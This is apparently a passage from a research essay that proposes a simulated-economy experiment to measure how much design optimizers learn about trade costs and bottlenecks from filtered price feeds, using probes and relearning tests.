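Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". A filtered price feed could leak information in a similar way, for example through part codes that begin with a supplier's initials.

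### An experiment

Nobody seems to have measured how much design optimizers learn about an economy from different price feeds. Researchers could do so in a simulated economy, where they would know every trade cost, bottleneck and event because they had set them. They could build on either of two existing simulators. *ISOMORPH* (2026) generates data from a configurable supply network and records the network's hidden state. SupplySim, from *Learning production functions for supply chains with graph neural networks* (2024), simulates firms that order from each other and lets researchers cut off supplies. Both focus on the flow of goods, so researchers would probably have to add a market that sets prices.

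They would then train identical networks on the same design tasks, each with a different price feed. They should score half the networks at today's prices and half at prices a year later, because only the second half would gain from forecasting. They would need many versions of the economy, since a probe can't detect whether a network represents a trade cost that never varies. For each feed, they would measure how much more the designs cost than the cheapest possible ones, and how well probes recover trade costs, bottlenecks and the causes of price rises. The usual comparisons with raw prices and untrained networks would show whether training had added anything.

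Some of the simulated economies should come in pairs that have identical prices for different reasons, such as a flooded mine in one and a surge in demand in the other. No optimizer could distinguish the two from prices alone, so if a probe did, the researchers would know that other information had leaked into the feed.

An optimizer with a low probe score might still have partial knowledge. Marosi and Antal found that a model's score on a withheld skill poorly predicted how quickly it would learn that skill. For comparison, they also taught chess models a scrambled version of the rule for escaping check, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule. Researchers could likewise teach each optimizer the economy's real trade costs and a shuffled set. If it learned the real costs as slowly as the shuffled ones, that would be good evidence that it had been ignorant of the real ones.

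If networks scored at today's prices learned nothing about the economy even when shown the full panel of prices, developers of same-day design tools could worry less about which prices the tools see. If the networks did learn about the economy, the measured design costs would show how much more designs cost when prices are restricted to prevent this. Results from small networks in a simple economy might not hold for general-purpose models, which would need a separate test using real goods with their names hidden.
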